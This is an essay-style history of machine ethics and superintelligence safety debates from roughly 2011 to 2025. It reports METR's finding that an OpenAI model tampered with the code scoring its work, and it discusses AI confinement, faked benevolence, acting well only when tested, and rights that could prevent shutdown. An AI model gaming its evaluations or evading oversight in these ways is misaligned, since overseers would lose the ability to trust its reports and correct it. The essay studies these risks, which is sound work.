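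Ross's duties are a good theory to test because the Andersons had already put three of them into a program, MedEthEx. On its scale, forcing brain surgery on people to make them happy would score −2 for autonomy, a serious violation. Leaving them alone would score at least +1. Under the program's rule, a 3-point lead on autonomy is decisive, so the machine would leave people alone however much pleasure the surgery would bring.

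That is a better result than any in the table, but a person supplies the scores in MedEthEx, and a superoptimizer would have to work them out from a definition of autonomy. If an autonomous choice is one made without pressure and after thinking it over, a very persuasive machine might lead people to choose the surgery in a way that fits the definition. The test would then show how well someone has defined the terms of Ross's theory, rather than how good the theory is. Muehlhauser and Helm would probably say the same about most of the other theories on their list.

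The test has a deeper problem with theories that are not about maximizing anything. Many Kantians think a person should keep his own promises, which is different from making sure as many people as possible keep theirs. But the genie enforces a theory throughout the universe, and the superoptimizer scores states of the world. Both turn a limit on the agent's own conduct into a result to bring about. A machine that followed Kant's ethics as intended might refuse to lie or kill and otherwise do very little.

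Muehlhauser and Helm thought that a Kantian machine would fail because of its literalness and superpower, but they gave no example of how. They could reply that nobody builds a machine to do very little, and that once it has another goal, such as curing diseases, it has a reason to look for gaps in the limits on its conduct. This reply is fair, but it repeats the argument about rules and does not show that the theory itself recommends anything terrible.

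### How well people know their own values

Counterexamples only show what people find repugnant, so Muehlhauser and Helm also looked in psychology and neuroscience for evidence that people do not know their own values well enough to write them down.

In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive. They then handed each man the photograph he had chosen, or sometimes secretly the other one, and asked him to explain his choice. Few noticed the swap. Many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, with remarks such as "I like her smile", even when the woman they had chosen looked solemn.

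The evidence about moral judgment was weaker. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that the smell of fresh bread, a disgusting smell too faint to notice, and feeling clean all significantly affect people's moral judgments, and they cited one study for each claim. Going by its title, the study about pleasant smells measured how well people did tasks and how willing they were to help, rather than their moral judgments.

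The claim about disgust has not held up well. Landy and Goodwin, in *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies in which researchers disgusted people before or during a moral judgment task. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which is very small. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and when Landy and Goodwin allowed for this, the effect fell to −0.01. The question is still open, and *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) lists several reasons it is hard to settle, including differences in how researchers produce disgust and in whose point of view participants take.

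Muehlhauser and Helm's related claim about cleanliness is also in doubt. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* describes an attempt to repeat two 2008 experiments in which people judged wrongdoing less severely after washing their hands or thinking about cleanliness. The new samples were large enough to give a more than 99 percent chance of detecting effects of the original size, but the researchers found no evidence of either effect. Muehlhauser and Helm had cited a different study, from 2010, so this result does not test their claim directly.

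These failed replications remove the most striking examples but don't undermine the main argument. Human values can be complicated and hard to describe even if smells don't influence them, just as a person can speak a language well without being able to write out its grammar. If anything, the replications are slightly encouraging for anyone hoping to describe those values, since moral judgments seem more stable than the original studies suggested.

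### The case for extrapolated values

Muehlhauser and Helm did not consider the task hopeless. They noted that people have desires about their own desires. For example, Mary wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't want it. They suggested that a machine should therefore perhaps serve the values people would have if they knew more, had more of the desires they want to have, and had reached reflective equilibrium, a state in which their particular preferences and general principles support each other.

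Philosophers had discussed "ideal preference" or "full information" theories of value for decades, and Yudkowsky's CEV is one of them. Muehlhauser and Helm classified it this way, which made it look less like one institute's private idea and gave other philosophers an existing literature to use in criticizing it.

Muehlhauser and Helm named several advantages of extrapolating human values. Extrapolation leaves room for moral progress, which a machine built with today's values would stop. It may remove contradictions, since people who notice that two of their preferences conflict sometimes give one up. The resulting values may also be simpler than present ones, and so easier to put into a machine. Finally, two people who disagree because one is mistaken about the facts may agree once both know the truth.

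All but the first of these depend on how extrapolation turns out. Reflection can also make a person's values more complicated. Someone who starts with the rule that lying is wrong may add a long list of exceptions after years of thought.

Muehlhauser and Helm were open about how much was missing. They asked, among other things:

- which method of extrapolation to use, and why
- whose values to extrapolate, and how far they would converge
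- whether a computer could carry out the extrapolation at all, and do so without causing unacceptable harm
- how to build the resulting values into a machine, and whether it would keep them while it improved itself
- how bad the outcome would be if the extrapolation were slightly wrong

Muehlhauser and Helm never applied their test to their own proposal, which relies on extrapolating what people would want if they knew more. A literal and very powerful machine would need a definition of that extrapolation. Suppose the definition lets the machine choose the order in which an imaginary person learns new facts. If the order affects what the person ends up wanting, the machine could pick an order that leads to a value that is easy to satisfy, such as lying quietly on the ground. Extrapolation may well survive a more careful definition, but rival theories could also survive if they were defined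 more carefully, so extrapolation has no clear advantage until someone writes that definition.

Muehlhauser and Helm did propose one piece of research, on the problem that people's inconsistent choices make it hard to infer what they value. An earlier method, by the computer scientists Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen, treated the inconsistencies as random errors. Muehlhauser and Helm suggested looking for their cause in the brain, which has at least two ways of valuing things. One repeats whatever worked before, and the other plans ahead by imagining results. If a woman chooses fruit on seven days and cake on three, neuroscientists might find that habit had overridden planning on the three days. The planning system might then contain a consistent set of values that her behavior doesn't show.

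Scientists could test this idea without building an AGI, but it assumes that people would side with the planning system if they understood their own brains. Many would in the case of cake, but a man who visits his mother every Sunday out of habit might not want to replace that habit with a calculation about how to spend his time.

Two readers' comments on Muehlhauser's draft also hold for the published version. One complained that the draft discussed the problem at length, said little about what solutions needed to look like, and then "just ends". The other thought the institute finally had a really good introductory article.

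### Replies in the same book

The official commentary on the chapter is a single page by Jordi Vallverdú, a Spanish philosopher of science. He liked the term "superoptimizer" but rejected everything Muehlhauser and Helm said about ethics, for two reasons.

Vallverdú's first objection was that ethics has no universal foundation. On this view, every community has its own moral code, built on "the shifting sands of prejudices and opinions", and no rational method can produce agreement between them. People could at most compile a minimal set of shared rules, much as a survey finds the most common answers. But Muehlhauser and Helm had declined to debate what morality is grounded in, and extrapolation requires only values that people would accept after reflection, whether or not those values are true. The objection is much stronger against the hope that people's values will converge, because if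 Vallverdú is right about how deep the differences go, a machine that acts only where people agree will have little to act on.

His other objection was that a being's body shapes its feelings and ethics, so superoptimizers with different bodies and minds will have their own ethics. This restates the danger more than it answers it, since Muehlhauser and Helm were worried that a machine's values would differ from people's because it is a very different kind of thing.

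No machine ethicist answered the chapter in the book or published a well-known reply elsewhere. But Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach wrote commentaries on two neighboring chapters, and some of what they said also applies to this one.

Allen and Wallach criticized Stephen Omohundro, who had argued that a rational chess robot with a simple goal would behave like a sociopath obsessed with chess. They accused him of assuming that machines will do something just because they can, a mistake that Yudkowsky had named the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy". Muehlhauser and Helm are less open to this charge, because they derived each disaster from a goal that someone had given the machine. Allen and Wallach also wrote that formal theories of rationality had been of limited use in understanding evolved intelligence, which often relies on simple rules of thumb. This objection does apply to Muehlhauser and Helm's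 superoptimizer, since nobody in 2012 knew whether a real AGI would have anything like a utility function. Allen and Wallach agreed that machines need careful design, but wanted it to start from the study of actual moral agents.

Only Allen replied to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had advised choosing the right goal and making sure that the system works outside its tests, which Allen compared to a stockbroker's advice to "buy low, sell high". He recalled hearing the tank story more than 25 years earlier and did not find it enlightening. His main complaint, in Eden and colleagues' volume, was that Yudkowsky cited nothing later than 2004, although researchers had since proposed quite specific designs for well-behaved machines. Allen wanted to know whether any of these were on the right track. He added that the risks might depend on whether advanced AI came from explicit reasoning or from bottom-up learning,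 and on whether it developed out of self-driving cars or military robots.

Muehlhauser and Helm had done part of what Allen asked. They cited a dozen or more works in machine ethics and explained why they thought whole classes of design would fail. But they dismissed each class in a few sentences, without examining how any particular program worked.

### Literalness after language models

Allen's remark about learning turned out to be important, because the most capable AI systems now learn from examples and follow instructions in ordinary language. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, then on examples and ratings of good answers, without writing a utility function for it. Asked how to make hospital patients happier, such a model may suggest better food or longer visiting hours, but will not normally suggest brain surgery. The model is much closer to Good's machine,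 which learns from examples and discussions of ethics, than to the Golem Genie.

A machine could be called literal because it fails to understand what people mean, or because it understands them but pursues something else. Muehlhauser and Helm's definition, on which the genie "recognizes" only precise specifications, suggests the first sense, but their argument requires only the second.

Yudkowsky had drawn this distinction in his own chapter. He imagined someone objecting that the AI would surely know what its programmers had meant, and answered that the AI does not look over its code and hand it back if it finds a mistake, because "The code is the AI". Programmers joke about a "Do What I Mean" instruction, and Yudkowsky thought a real version might be possible, but somebody would have to build it and could get it wrong. If the instruction were to maximize the programmers' satisfaction with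 the code, a superintelligence might rewrite their brains to make them satisfied.

Critics think language models weaken the old argument. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 could already judge fairly well which outcomes people would find acceptable. If so, developers have something close to the specification of human values that Friendly AI advocates had expected to be extremely hard to write. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that a system that took commands too literally would fail in unimportant jobs first, and its owners would fix or abandon it long before they trusted it with anything dangerous.

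Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that the hard part had always been getting human values into a machine's preferences, rather than into its knowledge. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a version of the argument that does not depend on literal obedience. They argued that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than write them line by line, and that training can produce a system that behaves well in the situations it was trained on but has other goals.

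There is some evidence that an AI model can correctly identify what a user wants and still act against it. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that measured its performance. When METR's researchers asked the model whether the user had wanted this, it answered no. Its training process, which lacked the model's common sense, had probably rewarded high scores however the model obtained them.

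Narayanan and Kapoor's point still applies to this kind of failure, because METR caught the cheating and developers can train against it, but it applies less to a machine that behaves well in tests because it recognizes that it is being tested.

The critics are therefore right that a capable AI is unlikely to wreck the world because it misread an instruction, and the scenarios in Muehlhauser and Helm's table no longer describe how a modern system would respond to one. But those scenarios were also about what a machine would do if its real goal differed slightly from what people want, and this remains possible with language models. The main difficulty is now making sure that the machine has learned the right goal, rather than writing that goal down. Muehlhauser and Helm discussed this problem in their few paragraphs on learning from cases, which now matter more than the rest of the test. They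 proposed giving the machine an explicit goal, but this remedy is not available when nobody writes the system's goals.

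## Yampolskiy and Brundage on why machine ethics cannot guarantee safety, 2011–2014

Muehlhauser and Helm rejected several moral theories with their superoptimizer test, but they still hoped for a machine ethics that would suit a superintelligence. Roman Yampolskiy and Miles Brundage doubted that any machine ethics could guarantee safety. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought machine ethicists had taken on the wrong task and wanted machines that could prove they were safe. Brundage, then at Arizona State University, thought machine ethics could do some good but that even complete success would not be enough.

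### Yampolskiy's case for safety engineering

Yampolskiy presented *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach* at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, Greece, in October 2011. He called it "misguided" to let machines make ethical decisions or have rights, and proposed a new science of safety engineering instead. He challenged researchers to build systems that can prove they are safe even under recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion.

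Yampolskiy was less hostile to machine ethics than the subtitle suggests. In a survey for the same conference, *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy 2012), he called ethics for superintelligent machines "one of the most fruitful areas of research" on the singularity, though he may have meant only that it produced many publications. The survey covers proposals ranging from a ban on faster processors to Yudkowsky's CEV. The paradox is that people fear superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense", like the machines in Muehlhauser and Helm's test.

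Yampolskiy expanded his case against machine ethics with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, for the philosophy journal Topoi. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), relied on these premises:

- Most machine ethicists only argue about which school of ethics to put into machines, and people developed all of these schools for human societies.
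- Ethical norms vary between people and between societies, so no single code would satisfy all of humanity.
- A machine that answers moral questions as people do has shown that it can predict their answers. It may have no motive to act on them.
- A machine more intelligent than its designers can probably get around any rule that limits its behavior.
- Rewards and punishments work only on a machine that needs something from people or has reason to fear them.

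The last premise was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people should care more about whether robots obey the law than about what robots want. In his view, a robot that respects property and trades for what it wants can live alongside people whatever its goals are. Yampolskiy and Fox accepted that law and trade might be enough for robots of roughly human ability, but they thought a machine more powerful than the state would have no reason to obey the state's laws.

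The complaint about schools of ethics was unfair to researchers who had built working systems, such as the Andersons with MedEthEx. Yampolskiy and Fox were more justified in writing that machine ethicists discussed machines of human-level intelligence or below, a point Shulman and colleagues had already made in Tokyo.

Yampolskiy and Fox objected to rights for robots because they wanted machines to be tools. They thought designers should leave out the desire for freedom, the capacity for pain and anything else that would give a machine a claim to rights. They also worried that if a million copies of one program could each vote, whoever made the copies could decide an election. These are good reasons not to build machines with such claims, but they do not show that a machine able to suffer would have no rights. Yampolskiy and Fox themselves considered robot suffering "a real possibility" and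 thought it would make some experiments unethical.

### From safe machines to human values

In 2011 Yampolskiy had asked for systems that could prove they were safe. In the Topoi article, he and Fox instead asked for systems with "human-friendly values that they provably retain", even while improving themselves. They also dropped "wrong approach" from the title and directed their criticism of machine rights at proposals to give rights to all intelligent machines.

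The new version follows from Yampolskiy and Fox's premise that a superintelligence can get around any limit on its behavior. Its safety therefore has to come from its goals, and the machine "must want to cooperate". They called this the field's grand challenge. Whatever makes the first machine safe should still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. Ideally, each generation would also produce a proof that it and any planned upgrade are safe, and outsiders could check the proof.

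This demand is much closer to Friendly AI than to ordinary safety engineering, and it makes the disagreement with machine ethics smaller than it first appeared. Yampolskiy and Fox wrote that a machine should never make important moral judgments about people unless people are confident, preferably with mathematical certainty, that they truly consider those judgments ethical. Meeting this demand requires working out which judgments people truly consider ethical. Machine ethicists were already trying to do this, though they accepted a much lower standard of certainty.

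They were probably also among the article's first readers. It calls on "authors and readers of this volume" to start journals and conferences on the ethics of future AGI, which suggests that Topoi printed it in a special issue on machine ethics or a closely related subject.

### Precautions until a proof exists

Yampolskiy and Fox admitted that nobody could yet prove a self-improving machine would keep its goals. They therefore recommended precautions, such as confining an AI to sealed hardware and asking it only "safe questions", whose answers people can check without its help.

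Their example was a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, exactly one of which works. Each takes three years to develop and test. If an honest AI tells him which to try first, he has the cure in three years, while a dishonest AI can make him wait six. Tossing a coin would take four and a half years on average. The dishonest AI cannot slip a dangerous invention into its answer, because the scientist designed both cures and the AI only chooses between them.

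This protocol limits the AI's benefits as well as its harm, since people can ask only about ideas they already have. Yampolskiy and Fox treated all forms of confinement as stopgaps, because a superintelligence might outwit its guards or use the tiny electrical currents in its own hardware in a way nobody had thought of.

They also proposed review boards like those that check medical experiments. Experts would decide whether a project was narrow AI, such as a mail-sorting program, or might lead to AGI. Projects of the second kind could face anything from supervision to a complete ban. They considered AGI research unethical unless safety was carefully designed in advance.

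### What a proof of safety has to define

To prove something about a program, people need a precise specification of what it should do and assumptions about its hardware and surroundings. The proof shows that the program meets the specification if the assumptions are true, but it cannot show that the specification is what people want.

If a pump gives a hospital patient a painkiller, an engineer can prove from its code that it will never deliver more than 5 milligrams an hour, assuming that the sensors work. But proving that the pump will never harm the patient requires a definition of harm. Too small a dose leaves the patient in pain, and a dose that is safe for one person may be dangerous for another. The patient may also refuse the drug. The Andersons built MedEthEx to answer the question of whether overriding that refusal would count as harm.

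| Property to prove | What people must define first | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A program never crashes with a memory error | Very little, because the rules for using memory are precise | Writing the proof |
| The pump never exceeds 5 milligrams an hour | The maximum dose | Making sure that the sensors and hardware work |
| The pump never harms the patient | Harm, including its relation to consent | Agreeing on the definition |
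| An AI and all its successors keep human-friendly values | Those values, in a form that still applies after many redesigns | Finding the definition, then proving that it lasts |

Even the simplest kind of proof can be valuable. Proving that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size gives much stronger assurance than ordinary testing, which can cover only some of the possible inputs. But a program could meet this specification and still give a patient a drug he had refused.

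Yampolskiy was therefore right that proofs can make software safer, but it would be much harder to prove that a modern AI model is safe. A language model's behavior comes from an enormous number of learned parameters, and nobody has a precise definition of good behavior to check them against. Vincent Müller, a philosopher who organized conferences on AI risk, raised a related doubt in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), pointing out that proposals to make a superintelligence friendly assume it will be an agent with goals. If it has no clear goals, it is hard to see what a proof that it will keep its goals would show.

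Yampolskiy and Fox worried that a superintelligence might learn to fake signs of benevolence faster than people learned to detect them. The great advantage of a formal proof is that a fairly simple program can check every step, so people do not have to trust the machine that wrote it. They still have to read the specification carefully, because a dishonest machine could offer a valid proof of something that sounds like safety but isn't.

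### Why a machine cannot simply trust its successor

Even with a perfect definition of human values, a self-improving machine would face a logical problem. Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. Before it builds a successor that follows the same policy, it must prove in general that any action the successor proves safe really is safe, because it cannot examine everything the successor will ever do.

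If both machines use the same system of logic, the AI has to prove within that system that the system's own proofs are reliable. Yampolskiy and Fox, citing a 2011 talk by Yudkowsky, warned that Löb's theorem may make this impossible. The theorem applies to any formal system strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs:

- If the system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.

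Now let *P* be the statement that 1 = 2. A system that could prove "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2 is true" could also prove that 1 = 2. A consistent system cannot prove that, so it cannot prove even this claim about its own reliability.

The AI could avoid the problem by giving its successor a weaker system of logic, since a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each successor would have to give the next a still weaker system, so after thousands of generations of intended improvement, the AI might be able to prove very little.

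Despite Löb's theorem, an AI could still prove some useful things about a particular successor, for example that it will never exceed a certain dose, as an engineer can for a pump. But the theorem makes it hard for the AI to trust a successor's reasoning in general, which it would need to do if the successor were going to face situations nobody had foreseen. Yampolskiy and Fox also saw a reason for hope, since an AI that started with the right goals would want to keep them and so would help its designers solve the problem.

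### Brundage's three limits

Brundage's article came out of AGI-Impacts, which Müller called the first conference on the risks of AI. The *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* published selected papers in 2014, and readers downloaded papers from the collection about 20,000 times in the first year.

In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Brundage (2014) accepted that machine ethics might make ethical behavior more likely in some situations, but argued that it could not guarantee such behavior because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world.

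The nature of ethics is a problem because some moral questions may have no correct answer. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) cite Brundage in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* for the point that if there are several independent values, it may be impossible to rank every action against every other. Suppose a hospital program can pay either for a hospice that will comfort hundreds of dying people or for an operation that will let one child walk. If neither choice is better and they are not equally good, the program cannot reason its way to a correct choice.

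This example shows that a machine cannot always find the best action, but not that the machine is unsafe. If neither choice is worse than the other, the program may do nothing wrong by picking either. A greater danger is that people may give a machine imperfect principles or training cases, from which it infers a principle that nobody would accept. Cave and colleagues credited Brundage with this point too.

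Computational limits matter most for a machine that judges actions by their consequences. If each action can lead to ten reactions, and each of those to ten more, the machine has ten billion sequences to consider after ten steps. A computer a million times faster could look only six steps further ahead in the same time. The machine therefore has to take shortcuts, as people do, and a shortcut that usually works will sometimes lead to a harmful action.

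A machine that reasons perfectly can still act wrongly because the world is complex. If somebody puts poison in a medicine bottle, a home robot with excellent moral principles may give the poison to a patient. In the 2012 paper *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, the roboticist Gordon Briggs showed that people can trick a morally sensitive machine into unethical behavior even in a very simple task. Briggs concluded that the machine would need sophisticated mental abilities as well as the ability to choose correctly when someone accurately describes a moral problem to it.

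A superintelligence would have less trouble with some of these problems because it could consider more consequences and would be harder to trick. But greater intelligence would not create answers to moral questions that have none, and it might make the world harder to predict. The superintelligence would itself be a technology whose effects nobody had seen before, and it could introduce others.

### Brundage on superintelligence

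Despite these limits, Brundage took the risks of superintelligence seriously. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage 2015), a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he wrote that Bostrom had succeeded in "demolishing" the view that people can continue to ignore those risks. He thought research was worthwhile even if highly intelligent machines were decades away, because the problem of keeping them safe was so large.

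Brundage was less sure that one AI project could quickly overtake the rest of the world. He quoted Hanson's argument that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it. He also quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that AI research might one day stall because problems get exponentially harder. If Bengio is right, the computational limits that keep a machine from reasoning perfectly about ethics might also slow an intelligence explosion.

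Bostrom's book explores several ways to choose a superintelligence's goals, including CEV. Brundage thought the book explained very well why simple approaches would fail, but that none of the better ones was detailed enough to use soon. His criticism is fair in the case of CEV, which still had no algorithm.

All three of his limits also apply to CEV. People's wishes might still conflict after ideal reflection, leaving no common answer for a machine to find. Working out what billions of people would want if they knew more could take an impossible amount of computation. And the machine would need accurate information about all those people, whose beliefs and circumstances keep changing. CEV's advocates could defend the proposal without claiming a guarantee, by replying that an approximation might be good enough and that the machine should hold back where people's wishes conflict.

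### Why good machines might not be enough

Brundage also argued, independently of the three limits, that even solving machine ethics as a technical problem would be "insufficient to ensure positive social outcomes".

Suppose a company builds a bookkeeping program that never cheats, protects its clients' privacy and explains every decision. The program may still put a million bookkeepers out of work, and whether they find other jobs depends on employers and governments. The program's design also cannot prevent a rival company from selling a cheaper program with no ethics at all.

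Safety engineering cannot guarantee safety either. A machine proven to do what its owner wants would only make a dictator who owned it more secure. Hibbard had called for public regulation in 2005, and Yampolskiy and Fox wanted review boards, so critics on both sides of this debate saw a need for institutions as well as good design.

Brundage thought Bostrom's book was weakest on this subject. Bostrom recommended speeding up beneficial technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, but gave little help in telling them apart. He stressed that AI projects should cooperate, but didn't explain how to get competing companies to do so. Brundage added that AI already affected billions of people, so governing it more democratically might be important whether or not anyone built a superintelligence.

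Brundage's claim is harder to apply to a superintelligence with both good values and great power, which is what Friendly AI advocates hoped for. Such a machine would care about the bookkeepers, and might be able to help them or stop somebody from building a dangerous rival. But people would first have to get through a period with many weaker machines and none that could protect them this way, and they would have to decide who should control the project that builds the superintelligence.

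### Whether a guarantee is the right standard

A method that cannot guarantee safety may still be worth using. Seat belts, for example, do not guarantee that a driver will survive a crash. Suppose a hospital's robots make 10,000 decisions a year and 100 of them harm someone. If a moral reasoning program reduces this to 40, it prevents 60 harmful decisions a year, even though it does not guarantee safety.

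Cave and colleagues replied to Brundage that they expected most machine ethicists to agree that a capacity for ethical reasoning does not guarantee good decisions. In their view, the case for the field rests on the more modest claim that researchers can make enough gradual progress to improve machines' behavior. Brundage had conceded that machine ethics might do this in some situations, so the disagreement is mainly about how much improvement is enough.

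A superintelligence may need to be almost perfectly reliable, since people might not survive to correct a mistake. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 important decisions, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that it causes none is about 37 percent. Reducing the risk to 0.01 percent per decision raises that chance to about 90 percent, but few people would want to switch on a machine that had a 10 percent chance of destroying them.

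The calculation also understates the risk, because the machine's mistakes may not be independent. If its goal is wrong, it may behave well in 1,000 ordinary decisions and then cause a catastrophe as soon as it has the power to pursue that goal fully. A better method of weighing patients' interests would not prevent this. Yampolskiy was right that a superintelligence needs a different kind of assurance from a hospital robot.

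However, his own standard may be impossible to meet. Yampolskiy (2018) wrote in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* that AI safety aims to let no attack past a system's safety mechanisms, but that this level of performance is "unachievable" because every security system eventually fails. If he is right, safety engineering cannot guarantee safety either, and people have to compare how much each approach reduces the risk. They could also decide not to build the machine, an option that Yampolskiy and Fox's review boards were meant to preserve.

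Machine ethics could even increase total harm if it makes people too confident. In the hospital example, 100 decisions, or 1 percent, were harmful. If a new program halves that rate and the hospital then gives the robots three times as many decisions, the number of harmful decisions rises to 150. This may still be an improvement if people would have handled the extra decisions worse, but the lower error rate alone does not show that it is.

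### Later replies

Cave and colleagues also offered a way to decide when a machine needs ethics. In their example, the only moral concern in an automated factory is that the machines must stop when a person enters. Recognizing a person may be technically difficult, but after that the system only has to follow a fixed rule. Yampolskiy's approach works well here because engineers can state the rule exactly and try to prove that the system obeys it.

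They thought ethical reasoning becomes important when designers can neither write a complete rule nor list every situation a machine will face. A care robot that has to balance a patient's health against the patient's autonomy is one example. An AGI would face such situations much of the time, so its designers could not avoid the questions of machine ethics by calling their work safety engineering.

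Cave and colleagues were not simply defending the field. They described four kinds of risk in building machines that reason about ethics:

- The reasoning may fail, or somebody may corrupt it. A small mistake becomes serious when a manufacturer puts it in every car. A hacker who reversed the comparison in a program like MedEthEx could make it prefer the worse action.
- A widely used machine may spread the values of the people who programmed it, even if they did not intend this.
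- Machines with sophisticated reasoning may acquire a claim to rights, and people might then be unable to switch them off. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted to avoid this by designing machines as tools.
- People may lose the habit of making moral decisions. They would then be out of practice when a machine handed them a case that was too hard for it.

They concluded that the benefits justify the research only if people can manage these risks, for example by restricting such machines to situations where little can go wrong.

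Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argued that the project of building ethics into machines rests on a mistaken idea of what ethics is. This goes further than Brundage, who thought the nature of ethics ruled out only a guarantee of safety. But a machine may not need to be moral in Sparrow's sense to avoid hurting people, and Wallach and Allen asked only for functional morality.

Stenseke was more hopeful in a doctoral thesis at Lund University. The thesis studies moral decisions using computational complexity theory, which measures how much time and memory a problem requires. Researchers can use this theory to find out which moral problems a machine can solve with the resources it has, instead of relying on a general warning about limits. Stenseke recommended building moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which they will work.

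In *Moral Machines: From Value Alignment to Embodied Virtue* (2020), Wallach and the philosopher Shannon Vallor considered what engineers lose when they remove ethical concepts from the design of advanced AI. They argued that people can be assured of a superintelligence's safety only if it has something like virtue or moral character. This is almost the opposite of Yampolskiy's position in 2011, when he wanted a proof of safety so that machines would not need to be moral agents. But Wallach and Vallor would also need a way to tell a virtuous machine from one that acts virtuously only while people are watching.

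## Torrance, Bringsjord and McDermott respond to the singularity, 2012

Three contributors to machine ethics wrote about the singularity in 2012, and they disagreed. Steve Torrance thought it made machine ethics more urgent. Selmer Bringsjord compared belief in the singularity to religious faith without evidence. Drew McDermott saw little reason to think that machines could go far beyond human intelligence.

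### What machine ethicists discussed in Birmingham

Most of their colleagues wrote nothing on the subject. A useful sample is The Machine Question, a symposium at the University of Birmingham in July 2012, part of a congress in honor of Alan Turing. The proceedings, which Torrance edited with David Gunkel and Joanna Bryson, contain 17 papers. Four of them are posters, such as Ruffo (2012), *The robot, a stranger to ethics*.

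None of the 17 titles mentions superintelligence, the singularity or Friendly AI. Mark Waser's poster is about self-improving machines, and Damien Williams's is about artificial intelligence in speculative fiction. Judging by the titles, one or two papers at most dealt with the subject. Two others are about drones and automated warfare, and most of the rest are about whether a machine can be responsible for its actions or have moral claims on people.

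Waser's title states his thesis that people must recognize self-improving machines as both moral patients (who are owed moral consideration) and moral agents (who have duties), for the sake of safety as well as morality. This is nearly the opposite of Yampolskiy and Fox's advice to build machines that have no claim to rights. One argument for Waser's thesis is that a machine with rights has something to lose by turning against people. But as with Hall's case for cooperation, this argument works only while people are strong enough to take those rights away.

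The symposium's organizers had asked for papers on moral status rather than safety, so it is not a neutral sample. The first paper, by Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby, shows how different the two subjects are. They argued that a moral agent must be alive in some sense, be aware of itself, and do the right thing for the right reasons. A superintelligence might meet none of these conditions and still be extremely dangerous, so a philosopher who wanted to know what counts as a moral agent had little reason to discuss superintelligence.

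Some of the participants knew about the debate. Johnny Søraker, who gave a paper in Birmingham, edited *Singularity Hypotheses* that year with James Moor and two others, and Torrance wrote about superintelligence elsewhere.

### Torrance on Friendly AI and consciousness

Torrance (2011), in *Machine ethics and the idea of a more-than-human moral world*, divided the field into practical and philosophical machine ethics. Practical machine ethics is the attempt to build systems such as care robots that respond to ethical concerns, advisers for doctors, and perhaps one day a genuine moral agent with a status equal to a person's. Philosophical machine ethics is the study of what kinds of moral status an artificial agent can have.

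In 2012 Torrance wrote that the singularity literature "perhaps does a service" by pointing out how intelligent and autonomous machines might become, especially as AI plays a growing part in designing later AI. He thought the consequences could be so far-reaching that it was even more important to stress the urgency of machine ethics work to ensure that "friendly AI" emerges, and he cited Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008. Torrance treated Friendly AI as part of a machine ethicist's job, while Allen and Wallach, who were more skeptical about the singularity, described it that same year as the concern of a separate community.

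Torrance's conclusion follows fairly naturally from practical machine ethics. Machine ethicists usually argued that machines needed some moral sensitivity because they were becoming more autonomous, and a superintelligence would be the most autonomous machine. Torrance needed to believe only that a singularity was possible and would matter a great deal, not that it was likely.

The best reply to Torrance is that a greater need for machine ethics does not make its methods work. Researchers may learn very little about keeping a self-improving machine's goals stable from a program that helps a doctor weigh three duties. Torrance could accept this and conclude that the field needs new methods, which is roughly what Yampolskiy and Fox asked for.

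In his 2012 article *Super-intelligence and (super-)consciousness*, Torrance also asked whether superintelligence, if it came about, would bring real machine consciousness with it "for free". He called this the "drop-out question". The answer matters for moral status. Parthemore and Whitby quote Torrance as writing that people grant other creatures some ethical status partly because of their capacities for thought and experience. Switching off a conscious superintelligence might therefore wrong it, while people may be free to treat one that isn't conscious as a tool.

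Whether a machine would be conscious may depend on how people build it. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that two systems with the same functional organization in the same world are either both conscious or both not, whether they are made of neurons or silicon. On this view, a complete emulation of a conscious human brain would also be conscious. But the principle doesn't settle whether an AI with a very different design would be conscious, because such an AI is not a functional copy of anything conscious.

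Consciousness makes much less difference to safety. A machine can pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything, and even one that feels a great deal may not care about people. Torrance's call for work on Friendly AI therefore doesn't depend on the drop-out question. However, the answer would affect which precautions are acceptable, because sealing an AI inside a computer for years is sensible if the AI is a tool but might be a serious wrong if it is conscious.

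### The argument that Bringsjord and McDermott rejected

Bringsjord and McDermott were both replying to Chalmers, who had turned I. J. Good's idea into an explicit argument in 2010. He used "AI" for machines of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for machines above that level, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
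2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++ before too long. He qualified every step of the argument with "absent defeaters", meaning that a catastrophe, a lack of resources or a decision not to build such machines could prevent AI++.

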